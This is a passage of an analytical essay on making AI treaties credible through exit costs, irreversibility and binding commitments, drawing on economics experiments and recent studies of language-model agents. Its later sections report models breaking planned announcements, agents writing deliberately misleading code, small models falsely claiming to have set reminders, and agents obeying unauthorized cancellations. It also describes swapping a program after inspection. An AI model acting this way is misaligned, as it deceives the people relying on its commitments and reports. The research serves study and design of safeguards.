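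If *k* is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. There is also an upper limit *K*, the penalty at which a government is indifferent between leaving for good and accepting the penalty to come back. If *k* is above *K*, the agreement works until the first severe shock and then collapses. *K* is lower for governments that care less about the future, so they need a lower *k*.

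A government makes the payment voluntarily and in public, because the others will otherwise treat the tariff as cheating and stop cooperating. No authority has to collect it, and the institution only has to tell everyone whether the government has paid. Openness also solves a problem in the basic game, where the penalty had to exceed 20 if inspectors caught only one breach in ten. A state that had to pay 20 to leave openly would be trapped in an emergency. But a treaty can set the penalty at 2 for open departure, which is always detected, and above 20 for cheating in secret.

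Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Fearon pointed out that states bargain harder over terms that will last, so the prospect of a long future can delay an agreement even though it would later help sustain it. If either side can get relief when the terms become painful, less depends on the original bargain. Their supporting evidence comes mainly from the history of trade rules. Members of the postwar trade regime had to compensate exporters when they used its main escape clause, and they invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, preferring less burdensome ways to keep out imports. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, ruled out retaliation for the first three years of a suspension. This history fits the claim that a clause can be too burdensome to use, but governments may have had other reasons for choosing the alternatives.

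The parties can also limit what they promise instead of setting a penalty for leaving. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who wants to save but knows that she will be tempted to spend. She also expects to learn something that only she can know, such as how badly she needs the money that year. If others could verify her need, she could sign a contract that set her spending according to it and avoid the temptation entirely. Since they can't, every choice she removes protects her from temptation but also stops her from using what she learns.

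Under a condition on how her needs may vary, the best solution is a minimum-savings rule, which requires her to save a certain amount and lets her choose whether to save more. Beyond some level of need, the rule allows no extra spending, however urgent the need. At that extreme she would always spend more than her earlier self would have wanted, so more freedom would only let her give in to temptation. Amador and colleagues suggest that a constitutional cap on government spending could work the same way. The AI equivalent would be a ceiling on compute that leaves companies free to train whatever they like below it.

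They also concluded that no flexibility is best if temptation is strong enough. Suppose she has only two possible levels of need, and spending is worth 50% more at the higher one. If her tempted self gives the future less than two-thirds of the weight it deserves, she should commit to the same savings whatever happens. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of this analysis by showing that the best contract can include a penalty that benefits nobody. Such a penalty can be worthwhile because someone in great need will accept it and someone who is merely tempted will not. The exit cost in the emergency game works the same way.

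### When no middle price works

A treaty cannot list every emergency in which parties may leave without penalty, though such a list would be the simplest way to allow for emergencies. Halac and Yared, in their work on fiscal rules, point out that no constitution can prescribe a policy for every contingency. An agreement about a new technology will have even more gaps.

A more serious difficulty is that other parties may be unable to see the emergency. In Bagwell and Staiger (2004), *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, each government knows how much pressure it faces at home but not how much the others face. A free escape clause is then worthless, because a government can claim to be under pressure whenever it wants a higher tariff. The same would happen if an AI treaty accepted a state's word that its intelligence service had found a secret foreign project.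 The state could have good or bad reasons for refusing to show the evidence. In the emergency game, states can still use an exit cost of 2, but they lose the benefit of free exit. If *q* is between 40% and two-thirds, they will sign only if someone can verify emergencies.

Bagwell and Staiger consider three ways to discourage false claims. The rules can fix the tariff that a government must charge when it invokes the escape clause, at a level higher than a government under little pressure would want. They can require payment to the trading partner. Or they can make a government wait before it uses the clause again. For AI, payment looks the most promising, because what one state loses the other receives, so states that expect to pay as often as they are paid lose nothing on average. A waiting period would be little use if invoking the clause once were enough to win the race.

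Very high stakes can rule out an intermediate exit cost, one that deters cheating but still lets an honest state leave in an emergency. Such a cost exists only if an honest state gains more by leaving in an emergency than a cheat gains in ordinary times. If racing alone is worth 11 instead of 5, the temptation to cheat rises from 2 to 8, and an exit cost high enough to stop cheating also traps a state that would lose 6 by staying. The parties must then choose between no treaty and an unbreakable one, which they will sign only if *q* is at most 2/9. AI could plausibly be in this position, since two patient states in the repeated game needed an exit cost of 11 when a lone racer had a 75% chance of winning for good. However, a permanent victory by an outsider would also be much worse than −6. If the emergency grows more serious along with the temptation, an intermediate exit cost may still exist.

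Parties may also differ in how tempted they are to back out. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a government should design retirement accounts for people who give the future too little weight. If everyone gives the future 70% of the weight it deserves, one account with a 30% penalty for early withdrawal is close to the best policy. If some people are much more tempted than others, the government does better with one account that people can use freely and another that is locked until retirement. By analogy, an AI agreement among unequal rivals might do better to make a few prohibitions almost impossible to leave and keep the rest easy to change, instead of setting a moderate penalty for leaving any of them.

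Finally, an exit cost set at the right level may not stay there. Suppose that it consists of the time and money needed to rebuild dismantled data centres, and that better construction methods reduce it by a quarter each year. Even if it starts at 6, the highest level that doesn't trap states in an emergency, it will fall to 1.9 after four years, which is too low to prevent cheating. The agreement would at least last until the exit cost falls to 2, because above that level holding is each state's best choice whatever it expects later. Finke's proposed four-month notice period has the same weakness. It matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and Finke notes that builders may become faster. The parties would have to restore the exit cost periodically, perhaps by adding to a deposit.

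### Whether self-binding is also an option

Option value seems to support avoiding irreversible steps when facing an unfamiliar technology. On this view, a government is safe if it signs nothing, because it can watch how AI develops and can always sign later.

The power to bind oneself is also an option. In the basic game, a state that cannot commit keeps its freedom to hold or race but can expect a payoff of only 1. A government that refuses on principle ever to restrict its future choices gives up every outcome that depends on others trusting it.

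Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, support part of each position. Earlier models had a government choose once between a fixed monetary rule and full discretion, but in theirs a government that does not commit this year may do so next year. With the parameter values they chose, a permanent rule beats permanent discretion in every state of the economy. Even so, the government prefers to wait in about 30% of years, when a large shock makes the rule painful, and it waits more often when uncertainty is greater. Yet if commitment itself costs nothing, the government is certain to commit eventually, and the chance that it is still waiting after five years is only 0.25%. They write that option value can explain delay but does not generally justify giving up on rules permanently.

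The government in their model loses little by waiting, because it can adopt the same rule next year. An AI agreement needs a willing partner, who may no longer be willing by then. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, makes the general point that delay sometimes means losing the chance to act.

In the emergency game, suppose that the chance of an emergency is either 10% or 60%, with even odds, and that governments will learn which in a year. Ignoring what happens during that year, signing today a treaty with an exit cost of 2 is worth 1.25 on average. If governments wait, they will sign if the chance is 10% and get 2.5, or race if it is 60% and get 1, for an average of 1.75. Waiting is therefore better by 0.5 if the opportunity to sign is certain to remain. Signing now is better if the opportunity has more than a two-thirds chance of disappearing.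 That threshold would be lower if governments raced during the year of waiting.

With an unbreakable treaty, waiting is worth 1.7 more than signing today (1.55 versus −0.15). A treaty with a moderate penalty for leaving therefore gives governments much less reason to delay. Haubrich and Ritter found almost no such effect when they varied the penalty for abandoning a rule, but the government in their example rarely had reason to abandon one. The effect should be larger for AI if governments think an emergency is fairly likely.

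### A pause can end, but some developments cannot be recalled

A government that stays out of an agreement keeps its freedom to build, but what it builds may be irreversible.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, analysed this asymmetry for polluted lakes. An authority that controls pollution can allow it to resume if the lake turns out to have been in no danger, but controls imposed after irreversible damage will not repair the lake. Trout may never return even after the water is clean, because another species has taken their place. The authority might also learn that later generations care more about the lake than it expected. In either case, the prospect of learning favours early control, because failing to act is the irreversible choice.

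Applied to AI, the argument favours a pause. Governments can resume development if they learn during a pause that the danger was slight, but if they go ahead and learn that it was great, they may be unable to recall models that developers have already published. This asymmetry is weaker for models that stay on their developers' computers.

A pause also does irreversible harm. Some people will die of diseases that a delayed system might have helped cure, and a country that holds back may permanently lose its lead to an outsider. We have to weigh these harms against those of going ahead, and we cannot tell from the asymmetry which are larger.

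The case for exit costs is also in tension with the case for pausing, because dismantling chips makes a pause more credible but slower to end. Fisher and Hanemann treat permanent damage as the extreme case of a slow recovery, and on that scale even a pause with dismantled chips is easier to undo than the publication of a model. The parties can reduce the tension if the pause has high exit costs for any party that leaves alone but is easy for all of them to end together. They can then resume development without much delay if the news is good, and each gives up only the chance to resume before the others.

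## Laboratory experiments: cooperation when contributions can be taken back

In the models, restraint is easier to trust when it is slow to undo. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, tested a related idea by paying 129 students at Caltech and Columbia to build up shared funds. Members could take money back from the fund in only half of the sessions.

The students played in groups of three or five. Each period, every member received 20 units in the three-person groups, or 16 in the five-person groups, and divided them between private earnings and the fund. The fund carried over from one period to the next, and each period it paid every member four times the square root of its size, regardless of who had contributed. After each period, the game had a one-in-four chance of ending. In the reversible sessions, a member could also withdraw up to an equal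 share of the whole fund and keep it.

Each unit costs its contributor 1 and raises each member's earnings by about 2/√*y* per period in a three-person group with a fund of size *y*.

- If nobody can withdraw it, the unit goes on paying for an expected four periods, so it brings the contributor 8/√*y*. A selfish member stops contributing when this falls to 1, at a fund of 64.
- If withdrawals are possible, the members in effect share out the extra unit in the next period. The contributor gets 2/√*y* now and a 75% chance of a third of a unit later, so she stops at a fund of about 7.
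- For the group, a lasting unit brings three people 8/√*y* each, so the best size is 576.

These calculations assume that members respond only to the size of the fund. If they also respond to what others did earlier, theory can predict the opposite, because members who can withdraw can threaten to empty the fund when someone stops contributing. Such threats could sustain a fund of 520 in the three-person groups. When members can't withdraw, the most they can threaten is to stop contributing, which is too weak a threat to sustain the best plan. Reversibility therefore allows both raiding and retaliation, and we can't tell from theory alone which will matter more.

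| Fund after about ten periods | Predicted if members look only at its size | Observed median | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, reversible | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| Five members, reversible | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| Three members, irreversible | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| Five members, irreversible | 42 | 350 | 800 |

Raiding mattered more. The reversible groups built only about 3% of the efficient fund. The irreversible groups built about half of it, so irreversibility was not sufficient for full cooperation. Earnings fell short by a smaller proportion than the fund did, because each extra unit in the fund adds less to earnings than the one before. A fund of 306 pays each member 70 per period and a fund of 16 pays 16, compared with 96 at the efficient size.

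The reversible groups started to cooperate, but their funds soon shrank. In three-person groups, the median fund reached about 40 in the second period, then fell to 20 in the third and 11 in the fifth. Withdrawals made up 28% of all decisions in the three-person reversible groups and 36% in the five-person ones. Reversible groups did not improve over ten games, whereas irreversible groups built larger funds in later games. Few games lasted ten periods, so the reversible figures in the table rest on only 17 and 15 observations, but the gap between reversible and irreversible groups was statistically significant in every period from the first to the tenth.

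Battaglini and colleagues also classified 79% of players in the irreversible sessions as conditional cooperators, who give more after others have given more, compared with 27% in the reversible sessions. The researchers had no good explanation for the difference. Perhaps players can infer little about someone's intentions from a contribution she can take back in the next period.

Making contributions irreversible in this experiment only protected what the group had already built. Nobody made any promises, and an irreversible contribution did not oblige its giver to contribute again. Irreversibility might help an AI agreement less, because one member in the experiment could take units that others had contributed, whereas a state that resumes racing can withdraw only its own restraint.

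### Pledges that can only rise

Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, varied whether students could lower a pledge before it took effect. The students played in groups of five, and each had 50 tokens per round. Each token pledged to the group account paid a third of its value to every member, so the giver lost two-thirds of a token and the group as a whole gained two-thirds. Members had 90 seconds to adjust their pledges while watching everyone else's, and only the pledges standing at the end counted. In half of the groups members could raise or lower their pledges, and in the rest they could only raise them.

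Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. However, over ten rounds they declined in the groups that could lower their pledges and stayed fairly steady in the groups that could not. This evidence is modest because each condition had only five groups. When players could lower their pledges, some put in many tokens, apparently to get others to contribute, and then hurriedly took them out in the last few seconds.

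In a second experiment with 100 students, each player saw only the lowest pledge in the group or only the highest. Contributions rose over time only when players could not lower their pledges and saw the lowest one in the group. These binding pledges helped willing players cooperate but could not make an unwilling player pledge. In the groups that succeeded, members kept their pledges about one token above the minimum, which raised it step by step. Three of the five groups in this condition ended above 75% of what they could have given. The other two fell below 10%, and one of them included a player who gave nothing in seven of the ten rounds and explained that this was the dominant strategy.

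A binding pledge can also be unattractive. Kurzban and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Chen and Komorita (1994) let players make binding pledges before they contributed. When a pledge bound only the person who made it, players contributed 36% of their money. When it bound everyone in the group to the same amount, they contributed up to 73%. All these pledges were credible, but a generous player whose pledge bound no one else risked paying much more than the others. An AI company that dismantles its chips alone has the same problem. An agreement that takes effect for all the companies at once could avoid it.

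Revocable pledges can still support cooperation. In Goren (2004), *Revocable commitments to public goods provision under the real-time protocol of play*, players could withdraw a contribution at any time during the round, but they contributed considerably more than players usually do when everyone decides simultaneously. The good in that experiment was all-or-nothing. A player whose contribution is needed to obtain such a good can have a selfish reason not to withdraw it, so irreversibility is less necessary to prevent withdrawals.

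### Why the steps should be small and hard to reverse

Schelling advised the two Red Cross donors to give in instalments. The experiment in *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) shows how this could work. Three players have six chips each, which they can keep or put into a group account. They cannot take chips back out. A player earns 10 cents for each chip they keep, and every player earns 5 cents for each chip in the account, up to a total of 12 chips. In one version, each player also gets a 10-cent bonus when the account reaches 12.

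With the bonus, three players who give four chips each end up with 90 cents, compared with 60 if nobody gives. But if they all have to decide at once, a player who expects the others to give four each can keep all six chips and get $1. If they instead give one chip each in four successive rounds, and everyone stops as soon as anyone fails to give, that advantage disappears. A player who stops in the first round ends up with 70 cents, in the second with 75, in the third with 80 and in the fourth with 85, all less than the 90 cents for giving in every round. Finding out whether the others will give also risks less money, since a player who gives alone loses 5 cents on one chip but 20 cents on four.

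The argument fails if players can take their chips back, because small steps then no longer limit what each player risks. In the fourth round, a player could recover the three chips she had given, add nothing and let the others complete their contributions. She would get $1 again, so splitting the gift into steps would have achieved nothing.

Players also need a reason to make the last contribution. With the bonus, the twelfth chip earns its giver 15 cents. Without it, a chip never returns more than 5 cents to its giver, so a selfish player will give nothing in the last round. Players who expect this have no reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first, as in the hold-or-race game with a known last round. Marx and Matthews worked out this theory in 2000, and the experiment partly tested it.

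Dividing the decision into four rounds roughly doubled giving. With the bonus, groups gave an average of 6.5 chips instead of 3.0, and 38 of 300 groups reached the target, whereas none did in the single-round version. Without the bonus, selfish players should have given nothing, but giving also rose, from 2.7 chips to 5.2.

Duffy and colleagues then ran a four-round version without the bonus in which players did not learn what the others had given until the end. Groups still gave 4.2 chips, so about 60% of the increase appeared without any opportunity to build trust. The remaining difference was at best marginally significant. When players had feedback, they responded to it, giving in 34% of cases after others had given and in 9% after others had not. One explanation the researchers offer for the overall increase is that some players give by mistake and have four chances to do so over four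 rounds. They also note that six chips may have been too few for players to signal much.

The experimental support for building trust in small steps is therefore weaker than the argument for it. Kurzban and Rigdon (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, also found mixed results when one player could invest in another in growing instalments. Two states that dismantled AI chips in matched batches would limit their risk, provided that neither could quickly rebuild, but they would still need a reason to dismantle the last batch.

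### Moving first under noise

When Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's theorem, commitment survived errors in observation once players had some experience. In a longer session with 10% noise, three of the 11 leaders committed in the first round and nine did in each of the last three rounds. The other two were the same people each time, and they said afterwards that committing seemed riskier.

Leaders learned to commit because followers mostly trusted the signal. In the noisy games, followers who received a signal that the leader had committed acted against it in only 7.5% of cases, compared with 10.4% when observation was perfect. They did not reason that if the leader was certain to commit, the signal would be uninformative. However, the errors in the signal were determined by numbered chips drawn from an urn, so followers had no reason to suspect deception. A government that receives a report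 on a rival's data centres must consider whether the rival arranged what the inspectors saw.

Binding commitments can also cause deadlock if both sides make incompatible demands. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested this with pairs dividing 12 euros. The responder could irrevocably commit to reject anything below a stated amount before the proposer made a final offer. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer would get only 2 without a deal. Responders instead asked for about half, and in later rounds almost every pair reached a deal, whether one or both players could commit. Pairs who could not commit continued to fail to agree in some rounds. The result is encouraging, but AI rivals who differ in chips and talent may have no compromise as obvious as an even split of 12 euros.

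Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose how much they would lose by backing down. Proposers conceded more when the loss was large enough to make backing down unprofitable. Many responders nevertheless chose a smaller loss.

### Promises that cost nothing to break

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, found that a promise between strangers can change behaviour even when there is no penalty for breaking it, which suggests that credibility does not require such a penalty. One player decided whether to trust another, who could then act in a trustworthy way or not. In some sessions, the second player could send a message first. Many used it to promise to act in a trustworthy way, although nothing enforced the promise, as Vanberg (2008) recounts in *Why do people keep their promises*. Communication made trustworthy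 behaviour more common.

Charness and Dufwenberg favour guilt aversion as the explanation. A promise leads the other person to expect good behaviour, and people dislike letting down someone who is counting on them. In line with this, players who thought their partner expected more of them were more trustworthy.

Worry about what the experimenters or other onlookers would think does not seem to be what made people keep their word. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that a double-blind repetition of the experiment, designed to remove the influence of outside observers, produced data statistically indistinguishable from the original.

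This is evidence against the claim that parties must deliberately attach a penalty to breaking a promise. Guilt may count as a penalty, but the players did not have to create it. The experiment does not show that a nonbinding promise is as good as a binding one, because promises reduced betrayal without eliminating it. That may be enough for someone risking a few dollars, but not for a state that expects to lose permanently if its rival cheats once.

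It is less clear why non-binding promises worked here when revocable pledges declined in the experiment by Kurzban and colleagues. Players in that experiment saw only numbers on a screen, and lowering a number did not break a promise to anyone. If this explains the difference, an explicit promise from one AI company to another may be worth more than a published plan that the company can revise.

### From students to states

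The rule on withdrawals probably caused the large gap between groups that could raid their fund and groups that could not, because nothing else differed between them. The gap also appeared among people who had every opportunity to learn that raiding would leave them all worse off.

The findings on promises are harder to apply to governments. Players in the fund experiment took home between $20 and $50, and those in the chip experiment about $15. Guilt can easily outweigh a gain of a few dollars, but the temptation to withdraw should grow with the stakes. A minister may also feel that loyalty to her own citizens requires breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and her successor never made the promise.

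Governments will also have less practice than students who played ten games. They may get only one attempt at an AI agreement, although they will have professional advisers and years to prepare.

The experiments are least informative about whether more irreversibility is always better. The best plan for a shared fund never involved withdrawing money, and no emergency gave a group good reason to regret contributing, so irreversibility had no downside in those sessions. To measure a downside, experimenters would have to let some groups discover, after contributing, that they needed the money back.

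## Experiments with AI agents that make and break promises

A computer program can read another program's code, whereas students in a laboratory have to guess what the others will do. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this can make cooperation rational even if the players meet only once. In his model, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

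In the hold-or-race game, state A might submit a program with two instructions:

- If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold.
- Otherwise, race.

If B submits the same program, both hold and get 3; otherwise, A's program races and B gets at most 1. B therefore has no reason to switch, even though the payoffs include no added penalty and there is no later round for retaliation. Two programs that always race are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

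Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that such schemes are brittle. If B's program had an extra space or a renamed variable, A's would race against it even though the two behave identically. A more robust program, FairBot, holds only if it can prove that the other program will hold against it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Two FairBots would both hold if they found a proof that both will hold, so the theorem implies that the proof exists. They find it and hold, even if their code is written differently. FairBot still has limits, because no general method can work out what every possible program will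 do.

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) studied conditional commitments more generally. These bind a player only while others do their part or a stated condition holds. They proved that in a two-player game such commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the hold-or-race game, each state can secure 1 by racing, so conditional commitments could make a lopsided deal as credible as a fair one. For example, B could always hold while A tosses a coin to decide whether to hold or race, which gives A an average of 4 and B 1.5.

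All these results assume that the program the other side read is the one that makes the move. Suppose B submits a copy of A's program, waits until A's program has read it, and then swaps in one that races. B gets 5 and A gets 0. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, list such changes after inspection among the difficulties for commitments made in code. Program equilibrium therefore still relies on some irreversibility, because the rules of the game forbid any edit between the inspection and the move. That ban may need to last only a fraction of a second in a single game, but an AI agreement would need to prevent edits for years, or repeat the inspection often enough to catch them.

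### Language models that read each other's code

Lin and colleagues note that modern AI faces a further obstacle, because a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that are hard for people or other networks to interpret. Researchers get around this by having a language model write a short program that plays on its behalf and that the other side can read.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand such programs. They collected 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names removed and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but a 12% error rate is higher than the 10%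 noise at which most of Huck and Müller's student leaders did not commit at first. The programs also came from a public library, whereas a rival might write one to mislead.

The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs against each other for ten rounds, with the same payoffs as the hold-or-race game. Each program played ten moves. Before writing its next program, an agent could read the one its opponent had just used. Agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead a reader, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

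The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round. Later programs mostly responded to the opponent's past moves, and many were variants of tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The agents could commit through code but came to rely on reciprocity. This was sensible because an opponent could rewrite its program between rounds, so its old code was only weak evidence of what its next program would do.

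### Announcements that cost nothing to break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied how language models behave when nothing enforces their promises. They put five agents in a group for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and acted after seeing all the announcements. The researchers used three models and six games, and ran each combination of model and game 20 times.

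| Model | Lowest share of announcements broken | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 62% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (Weakest Link) | 97% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 99% (El Farol Bar) |

Every model was sometimes honest and sometimes dishonest. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that intends to work hard benefits from telling the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Two of the three models were most honest in Weakest Link, where honesty was in their interest, which is roughly what the theory of cheap talk predicts.

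Most of the broken announcements were planned. In the games where agents broke their word most often, the private plan had already described the deviation in more than 90% of cases, except for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the figure was 4.5%. A rival that could read the plans would have known about most of these deviations in advance, although a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

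Breaking an announcement did not always hurt the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, so they broke 98% of their announcements and earned nearly the maximum possible for the group. The GPT agents broke about as many announcements, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned a third less. Some agents became more honest with experience. The Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds.

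When the researchers put different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. If two governments used different companies' models to negotiate, one could lose heavily because its model treated the other's assurances as binding. To avoid this, the governments would have to agree beforehand on which statements count as commitments.

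### Contracts that enforce themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) compares promises with enforced contracts. Two copies of the same model cross a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. One has red chips and the other blue, so they often need each other's chips. In the basic version, an agent can promise to supply the chip for a later step by its partner, but nothing enforces the promise. Across six models, agents failed to supply 32% of the promised chips when they were due, either by choice or because they had run out. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

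In another version, the agents could first negotiate a contract listing who would pay for which squares. A program then made the payments automatically, and an agent that could not pay scored zero. The two agents' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Haiku reached 91% without any contract, so enforcement was not necessary for every model.

The researchers also tested a contract in ordinary language. The agents negotiated in the same way, but a separate model read the conversation at every turn and decided whether the deal covered the next step. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one. Both kinds of contract covered too few squares, so the agents still had to make further deals. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed half as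 many, and when they refused an offer, they usually said they didn't need it because of the contract. A binding contract can be worse than none if it leaves gaps and the parties stop negotiating.

The coded contract also helped some agents more than others. On boards where one agent could finish alone, the weaker agent's score rose by 68%, while the stronger one's did not change significantly. A country that leads in AI may likewise see little reason to sign an agreement with enforceable limits unless it gets something in return.

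### Enforcement compared with repetition and delegation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to support cooperation, including enforced contracts. It tested six models, instructed to maximise their own points, in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. A score of 0% means that the agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means that they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The researchers also simulated selection, in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

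| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no help | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation among changing partners | 23–32% | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Delegation to a mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

The mediator is a conditional commitment of the kind Kalai and colleagues analysed. In the hold-or-race game, it would hold for both states if both delegated their decisions to it, and race for a state that delegated alone. If B has delegated, A gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by racing independently. If B has not delegated and races, A gets 1 either way. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than racing, so A can commit without risking betrayal. The only requirement is that A cannot overrule the mediator after learning what B did.

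Contracts were the most effective arrangement in the initial mix of models, but after selection, repeated play did almost as well with no binding. Deliberate irreversibility was therefore unnecessary in those games. However, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and no agent could win permanently by defecting once, as a state might in an AI race. *CoopEval* also proves that every arrangement except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation as a stable outcome, and that universal defection is still stable too. The large differences in the table come from how well the models found and trusted the better outcome.

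### When only one side is bound

A different experiment seems to show that binding contracts barely help. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions, many of them structured as prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival decides the same. Without any intervention, the models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. The researchers then added five kinds of intervention to the stories. Contracts raised the rate by 3 percentage points, the smallest gain of the five, so non-binding messages, another of the interventions, did at least as well. A mediator's recommendation raised it by 31 points.

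The wording of the contract explains much of this. Each model read that the *other* party had signed a binding agreement, but the contract did not bind the model itself. In the hold-or-race game, a player still gains by racing when its rival is certain to hold. The contract likewise removed each model's reason to fear betrayal without removing its own incentive to defect.

The same wording did harm in stories based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but they crash if neither swerves. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% when each model received a message that the other would swerve, and to 38% when it learned that a contract obliged the other to. Going straight seemed safer the more firmly a model could rely on the other driver to swerve. A contract that actually bound both drivers would have prevented the crashes,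 so the experiment is evidence against one-sided commitments, not contracts in general.

The mediator's large effect should also be interpreted with caution. In these stories the mediator could recommend an action but not carry it out, whereas the mediator in *CoopEval* made the decision for the agents. The result may therefore show how readily language models follow advice from a respected source.

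### Who may cancel a promise, and who can keep it

Schelling pointed out that the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. An AI agent that makes promises therefore has to know who can release it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether agents know this in a simulated office chat. For example, an assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once her agenda is final. Before then, someone cancels the request. That may be Alice, a colleague she has chosen to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot.

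Without instructions on who could cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of cases when an ordinary colleague told it to, and in every case when the manager told it to. Some smaller models made the opposite mistake of keeping a promise after it had been cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged Alice's own cancellation and then booked the room anyway in 69% of cases, apparently because it had lost track of the change. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models usually obeyed the colleague.

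The two mistakes needed different remedies. A paragraph stating who could cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's overall accuracy from 50% to 81%, but it did not stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises. Keeping a written record of each promise and its status stopped this in four of the five models tested with it. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 49% with the paragraph alone to 83% with both the paragraph and the record.

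The same distinction matters for an AI agreement that is hard for one party to leave but easy for all parties to end together. An agent that enforces it must ignore a cancellation from one government but obey one that all the governments issue together. Making an agreement hard to leave doesn't help if a message from the wrong official can switch off enforcement.

A promise can also fail because the agent never had the means to keep it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests, such as a reminder for the next morning. In the simplest set-up, the assistant had no tools and ran only when the user wrote to it, so it could not send a reminder. Four small open models still promised something they could not do, or said they had done it, in 46% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4%, though it also served as the judge that labelled the replies. Human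 checks suggest that the judge was too quick to fault the small models, but their rate was about 32% even on the lowest estimate.

Telling the small models what they could not do reduced their failures to 25%. But it made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, and some still promised a reminder without setting one. A stricter instruction to use the tool or decline made them refuse more requests they could have carried out. Having another program check each reply and send faulty ones back for rewriting worked better, although it could only make the reply honest and did not set the reminder.

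No penalty can make such a promise credible, since the agent will break it regardless. Tang and colleagues could detect the problem when the agent made the promise, by comparing it with what the agent's tools allowed. Negotiators could make a similar check before signing an AI agreement. A government that promises to cap all training runs on its territory needs to know where the large data centres are and have the legal power to stop them.

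### Whether AI makes commitment easier

AI agents have some advantages over people. Others can read the programs they write and test copies of the agents in thousands of situations before relying on them. Shi and colleagues collected about 126,000 observations, whereas nobody can rehearse a foreign government's response to a crisis. An agent may also be able to deliberately forget information. Schlegel and Sun describe a seller who must reveal information before a buyer will pay for it. A human buyer could look and then refuse to pay, but an AI agent could inspect the information inside secure hardware that deletes it unless the sale goes through. This irreversible deletion might also let inspectors' software check a data centre without retaining its secrets.

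These advantages last only as long as the agent stays the same, and its owner usually decides that. The owner can change the agent's behavior without retraining the model, by changing the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation 98% of the time when Cobben and colleagues presented the prisoner's dilemma as a story, but never when they showed it only the payoffs. A government that had tested a rival's negotiating agent with one set of instructions would know little about how it would behave with another.

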